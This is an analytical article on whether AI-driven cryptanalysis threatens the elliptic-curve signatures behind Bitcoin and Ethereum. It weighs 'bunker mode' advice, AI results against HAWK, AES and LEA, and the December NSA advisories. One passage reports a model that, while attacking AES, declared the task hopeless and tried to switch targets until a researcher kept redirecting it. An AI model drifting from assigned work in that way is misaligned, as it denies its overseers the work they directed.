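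A slow attack on validator keys would achieve little because there are so many of them. Roughly 35 million ETH was staked in 2025, and the rules allow at most 2,048 ETH to earn rewards under one validator key. Even if every validator had merged up to that limit, an attacker would need nearly 6,000 keys to control a third of the stake, which is enough to stop the network from finalising blocks. At a week per key, one cluster would take more than a century to break that many. A thief with a single validator's signing key could not withdraw its stake, but could get the validator fined and expelled by casting contradictory votes.

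All KZG commitments depend on one secret. More than 140,000 people contributed randomness to it in 2023 so that no one would know the result, but computing a discrete logarithm from points in the public settings would reveal it. A week's work could therefore be enough to undermine every commitment and let an attacker produce false proofs about data. This would mainly endanger the secondary networks that keep their records on Ethereum. Knowing the secret would not let anyone sign for ether in an ordinary account.

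Both systems use a curve called BLS12-381, so a method that worked only on secp256k1 would not break them. But BLS12-381 has an efficient pairing, which allows an additional line of attack that secp256k1 lacks. A general method for elliptic curves would presumably work on both curves.

The other infrastructure, such as stablecoins and bridges, may matter more to ordinary users than either. A stablecoin's issuer controls the token's contract with its own private keys. If a thief recovered enough of these keys to issue new tokens, a customer's tokens could lose their value even if they were held at a fresh address. Bridges, which hold coins on one network and issue claims to them on another, often have the same problem. Bunker mode can help here if the companies use it themselves, by handing control of their contracts to fresh addresses. Drake's list of large holders included Tether, the biggest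 stablecoin issuer. But these companies would have to change keys after every administrative signature, and their customers cannot force them to.

Drake never offered fresh addresses as a cure for all this. In his October post he said he would push to speed up the parts of Ethereum's roadmap that deal with post-AI cryptography, and Torpey notes that the Ethereum Foundation had already formed a post-quantum team in January. Ben-Sasson's objection shows why that work can't wait until holders have finished moving. It applies much less to Bitcoin, whose miners compete with a hash function instead of signing votes. (Bitcoin's Lightning network for small, fast payments is an exception, because the two parties to each payment channel have to give each other their public keys.)

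### What hidden coins would be worth

Taylor Monahan, a security specialist at MetaMask, the maker of a widely used Ethereum wallet, argues that if AI breaks exposed keys, markets and much else will collapse too. Even a holder who carried out bunker mode perfectly and kept every coin would then lose most of the coins' value.

The sell-off in early December was a mild preview of what a real attack could do to prices. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) cited estimates that cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in value in 24 hours, and that exchanges closed more than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money. Bitcoin reached its lowest price since August 2024 and fell harder than most other large cryptocurrencies. Nobody had demonstrated an attack, but holders with hidden keys still lost as much per coin as everyone else.

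Moving coins as a precaution can itself frighten people, as the transfer of 200 BTC out of four dormant wallets did that week. According to Torpey, the coins went to addresses that hide their public keys, where an owner following Drake's advice would send them.

Monahan's "much else" is harder to judge. Banks and websites use elliptic curves too. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, whose alarming posts preceded the fall in prices, was asked whether to turn all one's money into cash. He said he thought traditional banks would be fine and that he held no cryptocurrency. He did not explain why banks would be fine, but a bank can freeze accounts and reverse payments while it replaces its software. If banks can limit the harm this way, the damage would fall mainly on cryptocurrencies, which would strengthen Monahan's argument about markets but weaken her argument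 about everything else.

Prices would not necessarily fall to nearly nothing. When the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014, it reported about 850,000 BTC missing, some 7% of all the bitcoin that existed, though it later found 200,000 of them. The price took about three years to regain its earlier peak. Satoshi's presumed holdings are a similar share of today's supply, at about 5.5%. The comparison is optimistic, though, because Mt. Gox's customers could blame a badly run company, while buyers after a break would have to believe in a network whose signatures no longer prove who owns what.

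For someone who would otherwise lose everything, hidden coins are worth having at any price above zero. Monahan's argument affects how much trouble and risk the move is worth. Suppose a holder has $1 million in bitcoin and there is a 1% chance of a break that would empty the old address. If bitcoin then lost half its value, hiding the key would save $500,000, which at odds of 1% is worth $5,000 today. If bitcoin lost 99%, hiding the key would be worth only $100 today. A one-in-a-thousand chance of botching the move and losing the coins has an expected cost of $1,000. With these invented figures, the move is not worthwhile if the price would fall by more than 90%.

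That calculation assumes the holder cannot affect the fall in price. This is true of an individual but not of the industry as a whole, because the panic is likely to be smaller if thieves can take fewer coins. This is a good reason for the largest holders to move first, and it makes Monahan's objection stronger against one person's move than against a joint one. But even a perfectly organised migration would leave out coins whose owners have died or lost their keys, and thieves could still sell those.

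### Qureshi's two statements

Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the cryptocurrency investment firm Dragonfly, at first called Drake's warning "very sober". He later rejected bunker-mode "doomerism" and asked the networks to build protections instead.

The two statements are compatible, though they may reflect a change of mind. A person can think that Drake described the danger soberly and still think he asked the wrong people to deal with it. Hundreds of millions of holders would each have to change their habits, and each could make one of the mistakes described above, whereas a network's rules have to be set correctly only once.

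Qureshi's request was general, but others had already proposed protections of this kind, originally against quantum computers. In 2018 a group at Imperial College London published a scheme for Bitcoin to protect pending payments. The owner first publishes a hash that commits to the public key and a new, safe address without revealing either. After a long delay, the owner reveals both, and the network moves the coins. A thief who learns the public key then is too late, because a rival claim would have to go through its own full delay.

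The Imperial scheme works only for a public key that was still secret when the owner made the commitment, so it would cover coins in fresh addresses but not coins whose keys were already exposed. If Bitcoin ever adopted such a rule, the rule could rescue holders who had followed Drake's advice, even from an attack that took seconds.

Buterin sketched a different emergency plan for Ethereum in March 2024. After a sudden break, the network would undo the blocks that contained the thefts and stop accepting ordinary signatures. Owners would recover their accounts with a zero-knowledge proof that they knew the secret their wallet had used to compute the private key. An attacker who computed the private key from a public key would still not have that secret, because the wallet had used a hash function to derive the key from it. This could protect people who had never heard of bunker mode, including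 those whose public keys had been visible for years.

One gap in the plan is that some private keys did not come from a seed phrase, so their owners would have nothing beyond the key itself to prove ownership with. The plan also depends on someone noticing the thefts quickly. A patient thief could take a little at a time and make each loss look like an ordinary stolen key. After a few months, the network could hardly undo every block since the first theft.

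Qureshi is right that protection of this kind would do more good than any routine for individuals, but his position is weakest on timing. Neither network has put these rules into effect. Developers would still have to write and test them, and users would have to agree on them, whereas a holder can move to a fresh address today. If Drake's worst case of a few months came true, holders who had relied on the networks would still be waiting for these rules.

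### Which objections defeat the plan

Only two of these problems could make bunker mode fail outright, and both depend on how the break turns out. If an attack were faster than a confirmation, bunker mode would fail for anyone who has to keep making payments, unless the network had added something like the Imperial scheme. If prices collapsed to almost nothing, it would fail for everyone, since there would be little left to protect. Neither can be ruled out, and holders would find out only after the break.

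Herbert is right that the plan fails for people who have shared an xpub, but they can fix this by opening a new account and keeping its xpub private. Ben-Sasson points out risks that the plan doesn't cover. A fresh address can protect ether from a forged signature, but it can't protect a stablecoin if the issuer's key is broken, or a secondary network from false data.

On balance, bunker mode looks like a sensible precaution for large, rarely touched savings, especially in bitcoin, but a poor way to run a business or use Ethereum's financial applications. Drake's name for it suggests a shelter for the whole industry, and its use is narrower than that. It does cover the holdings he worried about most, the huge reserves that exchanges keep offline and seldom spend.

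## Whether AI's record in mathematics says anything about elliptic curves

Drake and his critics agree that AI has solved hard problems in mathematics. They part over whether those results make an attack on secp256k1 any likelier. By early December 2026 the published results ranged from theorems with no connection to cryptography to improvements in one step of a quantum attack on Bitcoin's own curve. (Companies had also reported discoveries to the US government without publishing them, and outsiders cannot yet compare those with the rest.)

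### Theorems

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42% of them. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so more than nine in ten went unsolved. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

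One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can solve only approximately. Suppose someone wants to split the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 88% of the maximum. The new theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP, and it sets similar limits for many other problems.

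This theorem is about what computers cannot do quickly, and several of AI's other successes also prove limits on computation. The October release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Another batch of OpenAI results, released in August, covered ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, there had been no progress on the main question in each for at least a decade. Aaronson writes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that one of these results shows that a central lattice problem is hard even to approximate. That is mildly good news for lattice-based cryptography, but it doesn't prove any scheme secure, because the result concerns the hardest cases and the schemes rely on the difficulty of looser approximations.

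The October release's proof about solutions in fractions depends on a new theorem about elliptic curves. But that theorem concerns curves over ordinary fractions, where mathematicians often struggle to tell how many points there are, and the number of points on secp256k1 is already public. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the release's most striking number theory result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, as "none".

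djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wider trend on 2 December by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

### Whether AI only finds counterexamples

One reason to dismiss this record would be that AI mostly refutes conjectures, by searching through more cases than a person could. OpenAI's best-known result of May 2026 gave this idea some support. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes it as a counterexample to a geometry conjecture that had stood since 1946. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still said that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

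The later figures do not fit the idea. Counterexamples account for 78 of the 372 results in the October release, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a slightly smaller share of AI's results (about a fifth) than of the results people had produced over the past decade (a quarter).

It would have offered little reassurance anyway, because a working attack would itself be a counterexample to a hardness assumption, and an unusually easy one to check. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October proofs within days, but a single test would disprove a false claim to have broken ECDSA.

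Whether AI can come up with new ideas matters more for elliptic curves, because people have spent forty years applying the familiar ones. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is good evidence that it can. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked towards a proof, found it horribly written and full of irrelevant citations. But she also told Aaronson, her husband, that it introduces a completely new kind of code (a way of encoding information), which she called "alien craziness". The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis seems to have needed less invention, since, according to the paper, it makes two existing methods work together.

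### HAWK and the other attacks of July

Anthropic's July results are closer to Drake's concern because they are attacks. The lattice signature scheme HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition that opened in 2022, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and verify a faster way to recover HAWK's private keys. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

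For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack because the number of steps still grows exponentially. If secp256k1 lost half its bits of security in the same way, the cluster imagined earlier would need 16 weeks to recover each key.

HAWK, however, is a much easier target than secp256k1. Few people had studied it for long, and earlier research had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in its lattice could attack it. That research left open whether anyone could find one, and the model did. When Hamilton asked which open problems would break ECDSA if solved, he was in effect asking whether a similar half-finished attack existed for elliptic curves, and nobody had publicly pointed to one.

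Anthropic also used the model to attack symmetric ciphers and hash functions. Its attack on seven of AES's ten rounds was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The gain was much larger for LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁸⁶ steps, while the new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. For the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon, the improvement was less than tenfold.

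These results partly support each side. Of the targets Anthropic described, only HAWK lost a large part of its security at full strength, and HAWK has the kind of rich mathematical structure that Drake worries about. The hash functions were barely weakened. We would expect this pattern if Drake's contrast between curves and hashes is right.

The sceptics can point to the ages of the schemes AI has attacked. HAWK, from 2022, lost half its security. The attack on LEA, from 2013, worked only with almost half the cipher's rounds removed. AES, from 1998, lost at most ten bits of security with three rounds removed. Elliptic-curve cryptography is older than all of them. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that AI has so far made the most progress against the schemes people had studied least.

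The AES work also shows how a target's reputation can discourage attempts. In the first runs, the model wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher, and it tried to switch to other targets. It made progress only after a researcher had repeatedly told it to look for something new. Human mathematicians may have avoided the elliptic-curve problem for the same reason. If many did, less effort has gone into the problem than forty years without a break would suggest.

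### The contest on Bitcoin's own curve

The ECDSA.fail contest is the only one of these efforts that dealt with secp256k1 directly. It concerned one step of the quantum attack, adding two points, which Shor's algorithm does repeatedly. AI agents reduced the contest's measure of the resources needed for this step by 86%, or about sevenfold. In a classical attack, a reduction of that size would amount to a loss of just under three bits of security.

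A further entry in October cut the number of error-corrected qubits to 893. Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, describes the design, which performs the same step and stays within Google's published limit on Toffoli gates. Ivezic also examines a claim that it would reduce the number of physical qubits by 25%, which is roughly the reduction from the 1,200 error-corrected qubits in the smaller of Google's two designs to 893. The number of physical qubits would fall by that much only if the rest of the machine shrank in proportion, including the parts that prepare the Toffoli gates, and those don't necessarily get smaller when one step needs fewer qubits.

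Drake's quantum forecast should take account of this progress, but it does nothing for an attacker with ordinary computers.

The contest also suited AI unusually well. The agents only had to make a known calculation more efficient, and a computer could score every attempt. Someone looking for a new classical attack gets much less guidance. They can time a proposed method on small curves, but most wrong ideas will fail to beat Pollard's method, without any sign of whether they were close.

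### Old RSA keys

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents guided by human experts had found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring these keys in bulk.

RSA dates from 1977, so these findings are an exception to the pattern of AI doing best against young designs. Unlike HAWK, RSA has also been used in practice to sign things. But 1024-bit keys were already weak. Their security is usually estimated at about 80 bits, which Drake considers possibly within a state's reach, and NIST told US agencies to stop signing with them after 2013. Modern websites that use RSA have keys of at least 2,048 bits.

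The findings fit Drake's view that RSA will be broken before elliptic curves. They support it only weakly, because EconoTimes reported his ranking in December, about a month after the announcement. AI was also more likely to make progress on RSA whether or not he is right about elliptic curves, because it had established factoring methods to refine.

### Constant factors and collapses

The table compares the size of these gains with what Drake's definition of a break would require. The bits for LEA are a rough estimate, based on what a desktop computer can do in an hour. (The RSA findings are missing because the announcement does not allow a comparison in bits.)

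| Target | Improvement by AI | Approximate bits | What it endangers now |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | From 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸ | 26 | Nothing, because nobody had deployed HAWK |
| AES with 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster | 8 to 10 | Nothing, because real AES has more rounds |
| LEA with 13 of 24 rounds | From 2⁸⁶ steps to under an hour on a desktop | 40 or more | Nothing, because real LEA has more rounds |
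| One step of the quantum attack on secp256k1 | 86% fewer resources | Just under 3 | Nothing until a large quantum computer exists |
| secp256k1, if Drake's break happened | From 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁰ | 68 | Every exposed key |

Most of AI's gains only divide the work by a constant factor, and no plausible number of such gains would break secp256k1. If a new idea each year divided the computation needed for the attack by seven, it would take about 24 years to reduce it by 68 bits (a factor of 2^68), and such ideas usually run out.

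LEA is different, because an attack that no computer could have carried out can now be done in an afternoon. It shows that a general-purpose AI model can cause a collapse in a single step, with no series of smaller improvements to give warning. But the model attacked a version of the cipher with fewer rounds, and cryptographers add the extra rounds to protect against better attacks. HAWK lies in between, because longer keys could have repaired it, unlike SIKE.

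Besides the faster Fourier transform described earlier, the October release includes a faster way to multiply very large whole numbers, which also saves a negligible amount in practice. A comparable speedup for the elliptic-curve problem would be big news among mathematicians, but it would reduce secp256k1's security by far less than one bit.

### How far the record should change the odds

AI can break Bitcoin's signatures with ordinary computers only if a practical shortcut exists and somebody finds it. AI's record in mathematics is mainly evidence about how soon somebody would find it.

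The calculation based on Laplace's rule assumed, for lack of data, that one year of AI research would equal ten past years. The count by djbinder allows a better guess, at least for famous problems. There were 32 solutions in half a year, or 64 a year, compared with fewer than 32 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or less than one a year. The pace has therefore risen at least 68-fold. The table repeats the calculation with that figure.

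| Starting view in 1985 | Break next year, if AI does 10 years' work in one | If AI does 68 years' work in one | If AI could find any shortcut at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea how likely a break is | 19% | 62% | 100% |
| Even odds that no shortcut exists | 0.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% |

In the bottom row, faster research cannot raise the risk above 2.3%, because someone who began with even odds that a shortcut exists is by now about 98% sure that none does. The top row has no such limit, because its starting assumption is that a break will come eventually. People who read the same news about AI can therefore reach very different conclusions about Bitcoin, mostly because they disagree about elliptic curves.

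The figure of 68 is probably too high for this purpose. The famous problems that AI has solved necessarily had solutions within its reach, but many problems do not, including the 3,600 or so on OpenAI's list that AI has not solved. Most open problems can also be settled either way, by a proof or a refutation, but nobody knows how to prove that the elliptic-curve problem is hard. If it is hard, AI could work on it for years and have no result to announce.

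The record might also make a shortcut seem more likely to exist, because expert opinion about unproven statements has turned out to be wrong several times this year. The October results that Aaronson picked out include faster methods for the Fourier transform and multiplication than many had thought possible. Another result answered a question he and a colleague had posed in 2007 about what quantum computers could do with the right outside help, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. Experts were right in other cases. For example, OpenAI's model also proved that randomness adds nothing essential to computations with very little memory, which few had doubted.

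These surprises are a reason to be somewhat less confident in every unproven belief, including the one about elliptic curves, but not to treat all such beliefs alike. People have probably tested the belief about elliptic curves harder than the belief that the standard Fourier transform was the best possible, because someone who could solve the elliptic-curve problem could have taken billions of dollars, while someone who doubted the Fourier transform could hope for a good paper. Aaronson's selection is also not a fair sample of how often experts are wrong, because surprising results get more attention than expected ones.

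### What would have changed minds

Drake reads AI's record in mathematics as a sign of what AI can now do, and the record supports him. The July work shows that this ability extends to cryptanalysis, and Anthropic says that a year earlier its models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Lindell looks to the same record for evidence about elliptic curves and rightly finds almost none. But he goes too far in seeing no logical basis for concern. If there is even a small chance that a shortcut for breaking elliptic curves exists, a tool that finds shortcuts faster makes a break in the next few years more likely.

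Several of these results could have seriously weakened the sceptics' case had they turned out differently. If Google DeepMind's agents had found a way to factor the 2,048-bit RSA keys that websites use with little computing power, nobody could have said that AI succeeds only against new or weakened designs. An attack on HAWK that kept working as the keys grew would have looked much more like the sudden failure Drake fears. If OpenAI's 372 results had included a substantially faster method for computing discrete logarithms on even one family of curves that cryptographers consider sound, it would have answered Hamilton's question.

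Drake would have had less reason to worry if the July results had shown successful attacks on the hash functions and none on HAWK, because his argument depends on structured problems being easier to break. He would also have had less reason if AI's theorems had only confirmed what experts already believed. A laboratory's report that its strongest models had failed to break small curves, the test suggested earlier, would count against his argument more directly, though Anthropic's experience with AES suggests that a first failure would be weak evidence.

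## Whether an attack has already been found

AI companies have not published everything they have found. On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced, with almost no detail, that companies had privately reported discoveries about cryptography already in use. On 3 December Drake made a far more specific claim, that AI had found a classical attack on the curve behind Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures, but nobody has confirmed it.

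### The two statements of 2 December

The three agencies were the NSA, which breaks other countries' codes and protects the US government's own; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the Office of the National Cyber Director at the White House. In a joint statement on the NSA's website, they wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They named no company, algorithm or key length. They wrote that they were concerned because the newest models can solve mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, and many security systems rely on such problems. Drake's argument in October started from the same point.

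The NSA (2026) also issued its own release that day, advising operators of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The often quoted phrase "some cryptographic systems currently in use" comes from this release. Its tone was also more alarming. In a passage reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

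They are compatible if the NSA was thinking about a longer period. Longtime Columbia University security researcher Steven Bellovin points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them decades later. Suppose an attack needs 2⁸⁵ steps and the price of computing halves every two years. After 50 years, those steps would cost what 2⁶⁰ steps cost today. Such an attack would not threaten anyone's online shopping next year, but it would be unacceptable for a secret that must be kept for 75 years.

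Cryptocurrency holders are somewhere in between. A signature doesn't hide any information, so an attacker who records one gains nothing once the coins have moved to a fresh address. But a coin that stays behind an exposed key for decades is in much the same position as the NSA's secrets.

### What Britain and the companies confirmed

At first, the agencies seemed to be referring to Anthropic's lattice papers, published two days earlier. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) presented the papers as the background to the warning. In *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, Sabin (2026) noted that the NSA had not said whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public.

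On 3 December, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography now in use and said there was "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes. They cannot have meant papers that were already public. Otto reported that the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, had asked most users to take a measured approach to migration.

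Anthropic and OpenAI settled the matter on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that the government had been referring to discoveries their researchers had made separately while testing unreleased models, and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. The weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", so they are not programming errors that an update could fix. The companies did not say which systems have the weaknesses, but they said that the US post-quantum standards do not. Those standards replace RSA and the systems based on discrete logarithms, including elliptic curves, so the weaknesses presumably lie in that group.

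The word "separately" matters for Drake's estimate that public models would need about nine months to repeat a secret discovery. If both companies found the same weakness, other developers with comparable models could probably find it too, though the companies may have found different ones. The companies dated their work only to "recent months" and are withholding the exact timeline, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the nine months has passed.

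The two companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Moving early is expensive, so the plan is better evidence of concern than a press release, but it does not point to an emergency. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

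### What the NSA told operators to remove

The NSA published guidance with its release, mainly for national security systems and their contractors. The agency told them to find and remove several methods it does not approve, including some that cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin point out that the agency did not describe any of these methods as broken or weakened.

Valsorda (2026) quotes the list in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*: DSA (an older signature scheme), elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521, the EdDSA family of signatures, outdated forms of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and all cryptography based on pairings. The NSA does not name secp256k1, but the list covers it as an elliptic curve other than P-384 or P-521. The table adds the usual security estimates from before December.

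| System | Typical use | Estimated bits of security before December | NSA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-384 | Government systems | 192 | Acceptable as a stopgap |
| RSA with 3,072-bit keys | Websites and software | 128 | Acceptable as a stopgap |
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | Websites and software | 112 | Acceptable for some older systems |
| P-256 | Websites | 128 | Find and remove |
| Ed25519, a form of EdDSA | Remote logins | About 128 | Find and remove |
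| secp256k1 | Bitcoin and Ethereum payments | 128 | Find and remove, though not by name |
| BLS12-381 | Ethereum validators | About 120 | Find and remove, as a pairing-based system |

### What outsiders infer from the list

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic software, published his analysis within hours. He concluded that P-256 and Curve25519, the curve behind Ed25519, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". His main evidence is that the NSA wants operators to look for 256-bit curves but accepts RSA for now. He sees the inclusion of pairing-based systems on the list as another hint, because they mostly use groups of about the same size as those curves.

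Valsorda also thinks the discovery is a classical attack, because a new quantum algorithm would not pose a significant threat without big progress on quantum computers, and the NSA mentions no such progress. He suggests that "immediate and widespread" could describe a barely practical attack, one that is a danger now but that few organisations can pay for. The wording also fits an attack that nobody can afford yet.

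The list is weaker evidence than it looks. The NSA dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms in 2015, so excluding it may only restate an old rule. It is harder to explain why the agency still allows 2,048-bit RSA keys in some older systems but makes no such exception for P-256. The NSA doesn't approve those RSA keys either, and by the usual estimates they are 16 bits weaker than P-256, which makes them about 65,000 times easier to break. The difference would make sense if P-256 had lost much of its security, but also if some old equipment can only use RSA.

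Bellovin read the guidance similarly. He began by saying "we don't know", but inferred that some curves are no longer strong enough and that AI has probably made no progress on factoring. His agreement adds little evidence, because both men were interpreting the same document.

Chae Dong-su (채, 2026) reports in *비트코인 secp256k1 곡선, 펜 플롯 작품으로 재탄생…출처 불분명 상수 없는 곡선* that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi criticised Valsorda for basing his conclusion on very weak grounds. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, also disagreed, writing that RSA was not broken and that elliptic-curve cryptography was still solid. It is unclear whether Joyce has seen the discoveries.

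Valsorda did not name secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, so applying the inference to Bitcoin requires a further step. Secp256k1 is the same size as P-256, but its constants were chosen differently. One of the constants in P-256 comes from a starting value that the NSA supplied without explanation, and cryptographers have questioned that value since 1999. Secp256k1 has no unexplained constants, which many bitcoin holders find reassuring. Satoshi does not seem to have chosen it for that reason, and said in 2011 that the choice was more or less arbitrary. Nothing public shows whether a weakness in P-256 would also affect secp256k1.

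### Briefings and rumours

Bruce Schneier added a rumour to a blog post of 3 December. According to Soghoian, Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Cryptographers call a system broken once somebody finds an attack that beats its advertised security, even if nobody could ever carry it out. A fall in security from 128 bits to 120 would count, and so would a fall to 60. The rumour could therefore be true without anybody's money being in danger. Sabin wrote on 2 December that earlier viral stories about AI and encryption had proved overblown.

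Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, a more direct source, wrote on X that the company had been "briefed on something", that it was "a big deal", and that he could not yet give details. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports that he also said the researchers had given the industry time to act before any methods became public. His posts are good evidence that briefings took place.

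They are poor evidence of which cryptography is weak. Prince told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, but on the same day the NSA was recommending 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. He may have meant his advice as a precaution, since a large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves. He soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026).

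### Drake's claim of 3 December

Drake went further than any of them. According to Basis Desk, which summarised a report by Unchained, he said AI had found an improved classical attack on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. He said secp256k1 "can no longer be considered unconditionally safe" and estimated that its security might fall from 128 bits to about 85. He acknowledged that the attack's running time was undisclosed and called his figures "speculative best guesses".

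"Unconditionally" is an odd word here, because cryptographers call a system unconditionally secure if it would withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. No public-key signature scheme has ever met that standard, and the security of secp256k1 has always depended on the assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. Drake presumably meant that holders should stop taking its safety for granted.

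Drake also thinks two other curves used in Ethereum, BLS12-381 and BN254, are worse off. Validators use BLS12-381, and many applications use BN254 for SNARKs, which are short proofs that a calculation was done correctly. The ranking is plausible even without a new discovery. In 2016, mathematicians lowered BN254's estimated security from 128 bits to around 100, and cryptographers designed BLS12-381 the following year with that result in mind. Basis Desk gives no figures from Drake for either curve.

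The claim's value as evidence depends on its source, which Basis Desk does not give. Drake made the claim a day after the NSA published its list. If he worked from that list, as Valsorda did, his claim is another interpretation of the same evidence. It would be worth much more if someone who had seen the result had told him about it. The phrase "speculative best guesses" suggests that he had not seen the result himself, because someone who had would not need to guess the number of bits.

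### What 85 bits would mean

A fall from 128 bits to 85 would reduce the work of an attack by a factor of 2⁴³, or about 9 trillion, but the attack would still need about 4 × 10²⁵ steps. The table compares that with the levels on the scale EconoTimes had reported the day before.

| Bits | Drake's view of who could carry out an attack | Compared with 85 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Nobody | About 9 trillion times harder |
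| 100 | Beyond any state | About 33,000 times harder |
| 85 | (his guess for secp256k1) | |
| 80 | Possibly a state | 32 times easier |
| 60 | A large cluster of graphics processors | About 34 million times easier |

This would not be a break by Drake's definition. A government with ten thousand of the clusters imagined earlier would need about 64 years to recover one key. This would still be the largest advance ever made against ordinary elliptic curves, and it would show that Lindell was wrong to dismiss the danger in October, even though no wallet would be at risk yet.

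The guess is close to the limit of what a state could break, so a small error matters. The same government would need only about two years per key at 80 bits, but about 2,000 years at 90. A person who calls a number speculative could easily be wrong by five bits in either direction.

For comparison, Bitcoin miners' combined speed passed 10²¹ hashes a second in 2025, enough to compute 2⁸⁵ hashes in about 11 hours. Their chips cannot be used to attack keys, because they compute only SHA-256, and a single addition on a curve takes far more work than a hash. But an industry with enough money has already built hardware on this scale, so Drake's view that 80 bits is within a state's reach seems reasonable.

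The figure fits less well with Drake's advice that Binance should empty two exposed addresses "ASAP". An attack at 85 bits would be no reason to hurry. His advice makes sense only if he expects the attack to improve or doubts his own estimate. Both are reasonable, since cryptographic attacks often improve after the first version and nobody outside the companies knows how well this one works, if it exists.

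### Replies from Bitcoin groups and browser makers

The cryptographer Jonas Nick, who helped write Bitcoin's standard for Schnorr signatures, called the evidence that 256-bit curves are broken "very thin", Basis Desk reported. That was true of the public evidence on 3 December. Two days later the companies confirmed finding mathematical weaknesses, but they did not mention elliptic curves, so his comment still holds for the curves.

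Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly. Joyce called the move to these algorithms a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. However, Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that a statement like the NSA's warning was "quite rare".

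The Bitcoin Security Consortium, an industry group backed by BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity Digital Assets and Strategy, replied on 3 December. It said that no public result demonstrated a practical attack on secp256k1 and that no public statement had pointed to SHA-256. It also stressed the difference between a theoretical weakening and a working attack. All of this was accurate, but it doesn't rule out an unpublished attack, and the group's backers have a great deal of money in bitcoin.

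The consortium added that Bitcoin contains no encrypted data for an adversary to collect now and decrypt later. This is true, but it leaves out the exposed public keys. Some of the coins those keys control will probably still not have been moved when an attack becomes practical.

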